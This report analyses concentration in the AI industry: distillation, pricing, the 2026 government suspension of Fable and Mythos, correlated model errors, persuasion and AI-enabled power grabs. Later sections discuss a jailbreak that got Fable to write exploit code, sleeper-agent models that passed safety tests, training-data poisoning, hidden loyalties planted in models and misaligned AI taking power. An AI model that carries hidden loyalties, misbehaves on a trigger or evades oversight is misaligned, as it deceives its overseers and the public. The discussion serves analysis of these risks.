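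Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, the cyber results support his accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples, and a model trained on it could be strong in general but weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 is. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills.

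Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation accounts for at most a fairly small part of Kimi K3's ability, and that Moonshot succeeded by scaling up known methods. The dates give this some support. Fable became public on 9 June and Kimi K3 was out by 18 July, so Moonshot would have had less than six weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. It could have used older Claude models for longer, but Kimi K3 would have learned less from them.

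Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a developer that keeps its best model internal is better protected against distillation than one that relies on contract terms.

Followers can also learn from what leaders publish or demonstrate. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. Another way to catch up is to steal information or models. Delaney and Acharya describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. They add that a thief would need to steal an internal model to reach the frontier, because the frontier has advanced by the time a model is public.

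People carry knowledge between companies too. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later worked at Tesla, joined Anthropic in May 2026, two months after his Nanochat experiment. Moves like this spread methods among the leading developers but don't necessarily help anyone else. Konwinski worries that the best researchers are gathering in a few closed laboratories because universities can't offer them frontier-scale compute. If he is right, staff movement helps the leaders catch up with each other and leaves everyone else further behind.

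### Lower prices and easy switching

A model that is several months behind can still take customers from the leader if it is cheap enough. On cyber tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI calculates that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at $0.28. These calculations use advertised prices, so some of the difference may reflect developers' willingness to sell cheaply rather than lower costs.

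The effect on demand seems to be growing. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong reports a surge in open-weight use because flagship models are "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. Some users may not need a model this close to the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

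Losing enough of this business would weaken the leaders' revenue cycle, but Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Demand for AI has so far grown fast enough for both expensive and cheap models to gain customers.

Business customers do seem to change AI suppliers. OpenAI once led this market, but Anthropic and Google grew so quickly over two years that OpenAI lost first place, according to Brookings. This evidence is indirect, since new customers who choose Anthropic raise its share even if nobody leaves OpenAI. Brookings argues that switching costs make customers reluctant to move, but that they will if the benefits are large enough or their supplier cuts them off. Moving is easier for firms that already use several models, known as multi-homing, because they only have to send more of their work to a different one. Chinese open-weight models are less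 of an alternative for large companies, whose in-house developers made little use of them as of March 2026.

Easy switching can increase concentration. When customers can switch easily, many will move to whichever model is best, so a small technical lead can bring a large share of sales. The leader would lose those customers just as quickly if a rival overtook it, but a developer that no rival could overtake would keep them even without lock-in.

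### Changes of leader

So far, rivals have overtaken the leader fairly often. Epoch AI has counted 17 changes of leader on its Capabilities Index, and its data from May show several recent ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 150.0 in August 2025, and Google took the lead in November when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. OpenAI retook the lead in December with GPT-5.2, at 153.7. Google led again in February 2026, and OpenAI in March.

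Some of these changes in the lead may be measurement error. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, while each score is uncertain by several points. But a runaway leader would have a gap too large to be hidden by errors of this size, and through spring 2026 no developer had opened one with its public models. The frequent changes are therefore good evidence that no single developer had pulled away by then, but much weaker evidence that newcomers can reach the frontier, because the lead mostly moved between companies already there.

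### If only the leader speeds up

A lead that has been stable for years could still grow quickly if one developer's research accelerated and its rivals' didn't. Suppose that a rival is 5 index points behind and that both developers advance 15 points a year. The rival trails by a third of a year, or four months. Then the leader alone doubles its pace to 30 points a year. After a year the gap in points is

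5 + 30 − 15 = 20.

The rival would need 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has already reached.

Published lag figures would show a smaller change because they measure the time since the leader was at the rival's present level, and the accelerated leader covered its last 20 points in only eight months. The LessWrong post distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier and can't be known until it happens. The two lags are equal when everyone advances at the same steady pace, but here the backward-looking lag is half as long.

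Unreleased models make the problem worse. Suppose the leader used to release its models at once but now waits six months. At the end of the year, its best public model is 15 points below its best internal one and only 5 points above the rival's, and it released a model at the rival's level two months earlier. Public data would therefore show the lag falling from four months to two, while the real gap had grown from 5 points to 20.

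The rival does much better if it gets the same speed-up six months after the leader, perhaps by renting the leader's model or building an equally good one. The gap then stops growing at 12.5 points. At the new pace, that is a lag of five months, only slightly longer than at the start.

Developers hold back strong models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may therefore be too low, since its index covers only models with enough public benchmark results. METR's evidence of a doubled pace at Anthropic also depends on models the company hasn't released.

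METR had detailed internal data only from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may have unreleased models that have improved as quickly as Anthropic's, or Anthropic may already have started to pull away. The public scores could look much the same in either case.

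## What follows when many people depend on the same few models

Many people can depend on the same few models even if no developer gains a large lead over its rivals. These people can then lose service at the same time, suffer from the same mistakes or absorb the same opinions.

### Fable and Mythos go offline

A government order can cause all of a model's users to lose access at once. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an order it received on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

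The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, even its small Haiku 4.5. If so, the order kept little from attackers that they couldn't get from other models. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and hadn't needed to.

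Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, in a second letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, 18 to 19 days after it disappeared. Anthropic gave no date for its return to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

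Foreign cybersecurity teams were worse off than American ones. Just before the order, South Korea's internet security agency had joined the Mythos programme, and Anthropic was reportedly extending it to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. On 30 June the company was still discussing with the US government when its international partners could use Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access to it by September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

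It is unclear how many people lost access. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but in November it had disclosed only about 40 million customers. The larger figure may include people who could reach the model through other companies' products. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a British member of parliament, hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK lost access. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 in June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that this was part of a separate dispute over whether Anthropic was a risky supplier.

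### What customers used instead

Most Fable users probably fell back on an older Claude model, because Anthropic made that the default. Anthropic told developers in a notice, reproduced in am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, that new sessions would run on the user's usual model or on Opus 4.8. Open Fable sessions ended in errors. Requests to Fable from other companies' software also ended in errors until someone changed the model named in the request.

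There don't seem to be public figures on how many customers went to a rival. Zhipu launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown, and its shares rose. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) thought investors had immediately seen the opportunity. The rise in shares is evidence of what investors expected customers to do, which may differ from what customers did.

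The direct damage was probably small. Fable had been on sale for only three days, too short for a hospital or a bank to build much around it, and Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for most work. An order covering every Claude model would have been far more serious, because Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously before this order, and that no alternative was ready.

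### How far a second supplier helps

Companies can reduce their dependence on any one supplier by keeping a second, and Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses now use a variety of models. It also reports that demand for Claude Code in spring 2026 was so strong that Anthropic had frequent outages, which gave its customers a good reason to keep an alternative.

Using more than one supplier gives less protection when the same fault can take them all down. Suppose that each of two suppliers is offline 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a fault that hits both, and the rest is still independent, they are down together for about nine and a half hours a year, nearly all of it because of the shared fault.

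On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare traced the failure to an internal file that had grown too large for its software to handle. Customers who had paid for both chatbots as a precaution may not have known that both relied on Cloudflare. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent chips from some of the same cloud companies, and the US government could order either of them to suspend a model.

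Switching suppliers also requires the remaining suppliers to have spare capacity. If Anthropic served 40% of business use, as Menlo's figures suggest, and all of it moved elsewhere overnight, the other suppliers would need two-thirds more capacity. They would struggle to add that much while developers are already short of chips. A second supplier is therefore a better backup for one customer than for all customers at once.

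A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these problems, since neither a developer nor a foreign government can switch the model off remotely. But the company has to pay for hardware it may seldom use and accept a somewhat weaker model. In a survey that Birchall cites, 46% of UK organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% put cost and performance first.

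### What financial authorities have found

Financial regulators have studied this kind of dependence longer than most, because one failed supplier could interrupt payments or trading at many banks. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main weaknesses that AI could worsen. Its follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked good data.

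*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three-quarters of the firms that answered already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the model providers.

These figures suggest that banks depended more on cloud providers than on model suppliers, so a bank with two model suppliers could easily have both on one cloud. But the survey dates from 2024, before coding agents became popular, and it counts how often firms named each supplier, so a supplier of fraud checks counts the same as a supplier of meeting notes.

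The Financial Stability Board also worried that firms with similar models might make similar trades. If many funds' models process the same news in the same way, the funds may all try to sell at once and push the price down further than the news justifies, even if every supplier's systems are working perfectly.

### One applicant, rejected everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong.

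An example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, and Maria is clearly the best. A manager at either firm ranks her first 70% of the time and last 30% of the time, independently of the other manager. A screening model is more accurate, ranking her first 85% of the time and last 15% of the time. The firms choose in turn, and a coin toss decides which goes first.

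If both firms rely on their managers, the chance that one of them hires Maria is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

If both firms use the model, they get the same ranking. When the model ranks Maria last, the first firm hires the top applicant, the second hires the next one, and nobody hires Maria. Her chance of being hired falls to 0.85. She is more likely to impress any one firm but more likely to end up with no job, because she no longer gets a second opinion.

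The firms lose as well, and yet each has a reason to use the model.

| A firm's chance of hiring Maria | Other firm uses its manager | Other firm uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its manager | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| This firm uses the model | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm has a better chance if it uses the model, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 45.5% to 42.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under much more general assumptions about how people and algorithms rank candidates.

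The effect on Maria gets worse as the number of firms grows. If five firms were hiring, with enough applicants for all of them, all five would overlook her about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵) if their managers decided independently, but still 15% of the time if they shared a model.

### How often rival models make the same mistake

If each firm bought its model from a different developer, Maria might get a second opinion again. That depends on whether the models make different mistakes, and the evidence suggests that their mistakes overlap.

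*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with a similar design had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs were different.

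The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model fails when the first does. This matters for anyone who uses one model to check another, because a matching wrong answer seems to confirm the first, whereas two different answers would show the user that something is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers' measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Even after this correction, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

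Shared training material probably explains part of this. Developers train on much of the same public text and test on the same benchmarks, and distillation can pass one model's mistakes on to another. Some products sold under different brands also run on the same model. For example, two coding tools may both send their requests to Claude.

Most of these tests use exam questions, which are weak evidence of how alike the models are in hiring or medicine. But *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, found a similar pattern in commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech, across 11 datasets. Cases that every system got wrong were more common than the systems' separate error rates would predict. When a system improved, most of the improvement was on cases that some competitor already got right,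 so the people whom every system failed gained little.

Having more AI suppliers would not by itself stop the same applicants from being rejected everywhere. Splitting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into nine companies would greatly lower the concentration index, but if all nine trained their models on the same text in the same way, someone who applied to nine employers, each using a different company's model, might still get nine rejections. Deliberate variety would help more. For instance, employers could judge applicants on different evidence or interview some of those the model rejects.

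### When the shared model is better

A model can also be accurate enough, compared with people, to outweigh the harm from shared errors. In the example, both firms would gain from a model that ranked Maria first more than 91% of the time. When nobody is competing for the same candidate, as in diagnosing a disease or catching a fraudulent payment, the total number of mistakes may matter more than how they are spread.

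People's mistakes aren't independent either, since managers share prejudices. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than applicants with distinctively white names. A model that removed this gap would improve on the managers it replaced.

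But the same experiment suggests that a monoculture could leave some applicants with fewer alternatives. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies lost to discrimination, so an applicant turned down at one of them had better prospects elsewhere. If all 108 companies bought one model with a milder bias, average discrimination might fall, but the applicants it was biased against could be rejected by every company.

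A shared model is at least easier to inspect. Investigators could test one model for a prejudice instead of looking for it in thousands of managers, and the developer could correct that prejudice for every customer in a single update. This benefit depends on outsiders being allowed to run such tests and the developer acting on the results. Monoculture is most worrying where neither condition holds and people have only a few chances, as with jobs, loans and housing.

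### How people absorb a model's bias

Models also influence what people think. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In one task, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. The faces were balanced, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers then answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The program amplified the slight human bias because leaning towards the more common answer helped it predict the noisy data.

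A new group then did the task with the program's help. Participants gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answers about a third of the time when the program disagreed, compared with about 11% when another person did. The answers they gave before seeing the program's also shifted, from about 50% "more sad" at the start to about 56% by the end. They had learned a bias from the program, and many underestimated how much it had influenced them.

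The experiment covers one full cycle of the feedback loop, from people to a model and back to people. A further experiment used a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, while white men held about 45% of such jobs in the United States. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager about 38% of the time, up from 32% before.

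People who worked with an accurate program, by contrast, became more accurate themselves in a task about moving dots. So whether a model's influence helps or harms people depends on the quality of the model. But when only a few models are in use, a bias in one of them reaches many people, and fewer of their friends and colleagues use a different model and could correct them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

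*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from new data. If this loop continues, people's opinions could become less varied and might converge on false beliefs.

In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and listens to an AI that learns from the whole group. If people and the AI give enough weight to each other's estimates, the group can become certain of a wrong value and stay there.

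The trouble comes from people counting the same evidence repeatedly. In a simplified example, everyone starts with one observation and treats each AI summary of the group's beliefs as new evidence, worth as much as everything they knew before. After one round they feel as sure as if they had made two observations, and after ten rounds as if they had made 1,024, although nobody has observed anything new. At the start, a new observation would have moved a person's belief halfway towards it. After ten rounds, it moves the belief only about a thousandth of the way, so even a plainly wrong estimate is hard to correct.

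Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after OpenAI introduced new versions of its models.

This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence. A new version may attract different users or be good for different tasks, and either could narrow the range of topics without changing anyone's beliefs. People who use a free chatbot on a research site are also an unusual group. The mathematical argument is sounder, but it doesn't establish how much people trust a chatbot, and people also keep learning from sources other than AI.

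Competition between developers may not add much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models open-ended requests and found that models from different developers often produced very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river or a weaver.

### Models that set out to persuade

In the experiments so far, the AI influenced people unintentionally, but a model can also argue for a position on purpose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than most persuasion research, which relies on questionnaire answers.

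Persuasive skill matters more when one system talks to many people. Human canvassers differ in personality, and some will refuse a script they find dishonest, but a model can follow the same instruction in every conversation. A change to ChatGPT that shifted the views of one in a hundred weekly users would affect about 12 million people. Nobody has shown that a developer has used a popular chatbot in this way.

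An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested whether changes in opinion last after an experiment ends. Almost 77,000 people in the UK took part, with 19 models arguing about 707 political issues. When the researchers asked some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained. A person who uses a chatbot every week would have another conversation long before the effect of the last one had worn off.

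Some persuasive effects fade less. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who each believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. The effect may have lasted partly because the AI was arguing for what was true. In the 2025 study, however, the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

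A better reason for doubt is that participants in these studies agree to have a conversation and then pay attention to it. Most people ignore political messages, and in an election the other side can use AI too, so a single campaign is less likely to cause a sudden swing than one would expect from the experimental results. This doubt applies less to the assistants people already consult every day, since those users have chosen to listen and may not think of the answer as an argument. To measure this influence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistants for many months and then compare their opinions, which would require the cooperation of the companies that run the assistants.

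## Whether control over advanced AI could pass to a few people

A developer that wanted its chatbot to favour one political party would need engineers to make the change, testers to approve it, and everyone who knew about it to keep quiet. Rulers and company heads have always depended on other people in this way. A president who orders an illegal arrest needs police officers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

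Several writers think that AI could end this dependence. Their versions differ, but most rely on some form of this argument:

1. AI systems take over work from the employees, officials and soldiers whose cooperation power now requires.
2. A few firms direct most of this AI work.
3. The firms run their best systems internally, where outsiders can't see them.
4. A small group could therefore act without the consent that has limited earlier rulers and firms.

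### How this differs from market power

Evidence of market concentration, which people sometimes cite for this argument, supports a more modest claim. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary harms of a market with a few dominant developers. Specialised models struggle to find customers, even where they perform better, because most people use one assistant for everything. The race for market share also gives developers a reason to test too little and under-report risks. Several members of the team work for Martian, which sells software that routes each request to a suitable model, so they would gain from a less concentrated market.

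These harms can be large, but courts, regulators and competitors can still correct them. When the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, the company complied, because its power over the oil trade did not enable it to defy the government. The catastrophic claim is that an AI company, or a faction inside a government, could become strong enough to ignore such a ruling. A concentration index of 2,770 for business customers is little evidence for that claim.

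A seizure of power might also be much harder to undo than a monopoly. Dictators have to worry that their generals will desert them, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Better surveillance would help such a regime find its opponents, though it could also help an elected government discover a coup plot.

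### Fewer people who could refuse

A plan that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance is about 77%. Real colleagues influence each other, and exposure doesn't always stop a plan, but removing 95 potential witnesses would still have a large effect.

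On one view, automated AI research matters more because it concentrates control than because it speeds up research. Even if research got no faster, a developer whose models did most of the work would have fewer researchers who could question a decision or warn the authorities. This could happen without anyone intending it, because AI labour may cost much less than engineers' salaries and people who check every step slow the work down, so a company that kept its engineers could lose to one that replaced them. The company would also be easier to take over, because a criminal or a government can threaten three executives more easily than a thousand engineers, so the people who first gained control might not keep it.

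Automation could also improve oversight. When AI makes each researcher more productive, a developer may want to hire more of them, at least for a while, so more people could notice misconduct. The developer could also assign AI systems to audit its research and report misconduct, but the reports would be of little use if the executives being monitored controlled those systems.

So far, developers have added AI labour without cutting many jobs. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank, predicted that each frontier developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that AI would soon make up the vast majority of it. Anthropic's automation index suggests a shift in this direction, but the company was also hiring, so the number of employees who could object to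 its decisions was probably rising.

### Coups with the help of AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply the argument to the seizure of a state. They identify three ways in which AI could help a small group:

- Loyalty to a few people: a leader gives AI systems the work of officials, officers or staff, and the systems obey the leader alone.
- Hidden loyalties: someone who controls a model's training makes it secretly serve them, and it goes on doing so after a government or an army adopts it.
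- Exclusive access: a few people can use models that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

Researchers have tested a simple form of hidden loyalty. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2024 experiment that produced "sleeper agent" models, which passed all safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. A corrupted model that helped train its successors could pass the fault on to them. These results make hidden loyalties a reasonable concern, but a model that misbehaves in response to a trigger is much simpler than one that works towards a coup for months without anyone noticing.

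*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a coup might start inside an AI company. It comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In the report's hypothetical example, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may intend to abuse it from the start, or gradually start using it for their own purposes. They could later use it to manipulate the public, break into automated military systems, or develop weapons in secret, and then paralyse the government's defences before anyone could organise resistance.

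Stix and colleagues also describe an unintended route. A government could come to depend on one company's AI for strategic operations, which would give the company political influence it had never sought. This could happen with much less capable AI than a coup would require, and without anyone breaking the law.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from their developers', to seize power for itself. They would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. This risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead anyway, and the result might be worse than an ordinary dictatorship.

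### What outsiders can't see

Secrecy matters because governments, journalists and rivals can't respond to a capability they don't know about. Stix and colleagues point out that large data centres have been a visible sign of progress in AI, but a company could speed up its research through better software without building more of them. In their example, automated research makes a company's algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. The company then makes a year's normal progress in six months (9^0.5 = 3), and an outsider who counts its chips sees no change.

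*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* adds that most of the public and most policymakers might miss the early stages of a dramatic acceleration, even if the models were for sale. Commentators might then conclude that research automation had again fallen short of its promises.

The premise about secrecy is well supported, since METR relied on models and evidence that the public can't see when it found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. But Anthropic gave METR's staff access and warned investors that it was close to its own threshold.

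A plot is also much harder to keep secret than a model. Hundreds of employees may use an unreleased model every day, and some of them would probably notice if an executive used it to plan an attack on the government. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public information about how companies use models internally. This makes abuse harder to rule out, but it is not evidence that any has occurred.

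Delaying release also has benefits, so earlier release isn't necessarily the answer. Delaney and Acharya suggest that society could use the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Such delays would be less of a political risk if officials or independent inspectors knew what the company had built and who was using it.

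### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests reasonably well because people influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. A government that impoverishes its citizens collects less tax, and if it abuses them, its soldiers and officials may stop obeying.

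The argument then proceeds in steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work.
2. Companies and governments that use it outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions need people less, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. Changes in one area weaken people's influence in others. For example, companies with little need for workers use their profits to lobby for laws that help them replace more workers.
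5. People eventually can't command enough resources or influence to change course.

Normally one institution can correct another, as when a government regulates companies that mistreat their workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will fail if companies, governments and cultural institutions all come to depend less on people at about the same time.

Rentier states, which live largely on income from natural resources such as oil, offer a historical comparison. Their governments need less tax from citizens and are often less accountable to them. An economy run by AI could put every government in a similar position. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one, so institutions that people built when the state needed them can outlast that need. Nobody knows whether such institutions would also survive if the state stopped needing human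 soldiers and officials.

This version also differs from the numbered argument in concluding that control might eventually belong to no one, not even a few people. Company owners might benefit at first, but an owner who insisted on making decisions personally could lose to a competitor who left them to AI.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their account, society drifts towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict and people have sometimes changed how those technologies were used. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Workers could strike, voters could demand limits, and some countries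 could adopt AI much more slowly than others.

The objection is sound but incomplete, because some kinds of resistance work only while the people resisting are needed. A strike by dock workers is effective because ships can't unload without them, and it would achieve little once machines did the work. People may therefore have to resist before institutions stop needing them, while the harm is still hard to see.

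Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the transition peaceful either. People act on what they believe is coming, much as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity". For example, a government that feared losing power to a company might take the company over, even if its AI was less powerful than the government believed.

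### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument against such scenarios is that AI will spread too slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had reorganised their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of "superintelligence" as incoherent.

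In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion, which run at different speeds. In slides of the same name, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and AI code editors as an example of innovation. Diffusion begins when people use such products and continues as they adapt their work to them. A model can do very well on tests without being a useful product, and even when a product is useful, an organisation can take years to change its procedures to use it. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because of safety rules and the habits of institutions.

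If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will need human judges, police officers and soldiers for a long time. They still list concentrated power among the large risks of AI, together with mass surveillance and democratic decline, and think such risks deserve more attention than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They also deny that their case depends on any single disappointing model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it strange that interest in their earlier essay grew after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people.

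Farrell and Shalizi make a related criticism in an essay quoted by beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They mock predictions that artificial general intelligence will dissolve human institutions like an alchemist's solvent, leaving pure progress behind.

The slow-diffusion argument is weaker when applied to the AI companies themselves. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in about 15 months. Adoption could be this quick because the company needed no regulator's permission and its staff understood the tool. Slow adoption elsewhere might even help a plotter with exclusive access to a strong model, because the intended victims would have worse defences.

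But a coup has to succeed outside the company. A plotter can't use an automated army to seize power while the army still consists mostly of people, and an AI system can't replace a ministry that has barely begun to use it. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against the risk of gradual disempowerment and of coups that depend on automated armies, at least for the next decade or so. It is a weaker argument against the risk of a coup that relies mainly on hacking or on persuading existing officers to join. Armies at war may also adopt AI much faster than hospitals or courts.

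### Governments and rival developers

A company that wanted to seize power would also have to defeat a state. Governments have courts, police and soldiers, and data centres are large, immovable and need enormous amounts of electricity. If a company openly rebelled, the government would probably cut off its electricity before it could accomplish much. The June 2026 suspension of Fable and Mythos was a sign of how much power the US government has over a developer.

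This objection is convincing for a public confrontation, but less so if the government doesn't know about the threat or if its own security agencies can't work without the company's models. It also doesn't apply to a coup by someone already in government. A head of state who wanted to replace reluctant officials with obedient AI could use the same authority to demand it from the developers. A strong state is then part of the danger, and a company that could refuse would be a safeguard.

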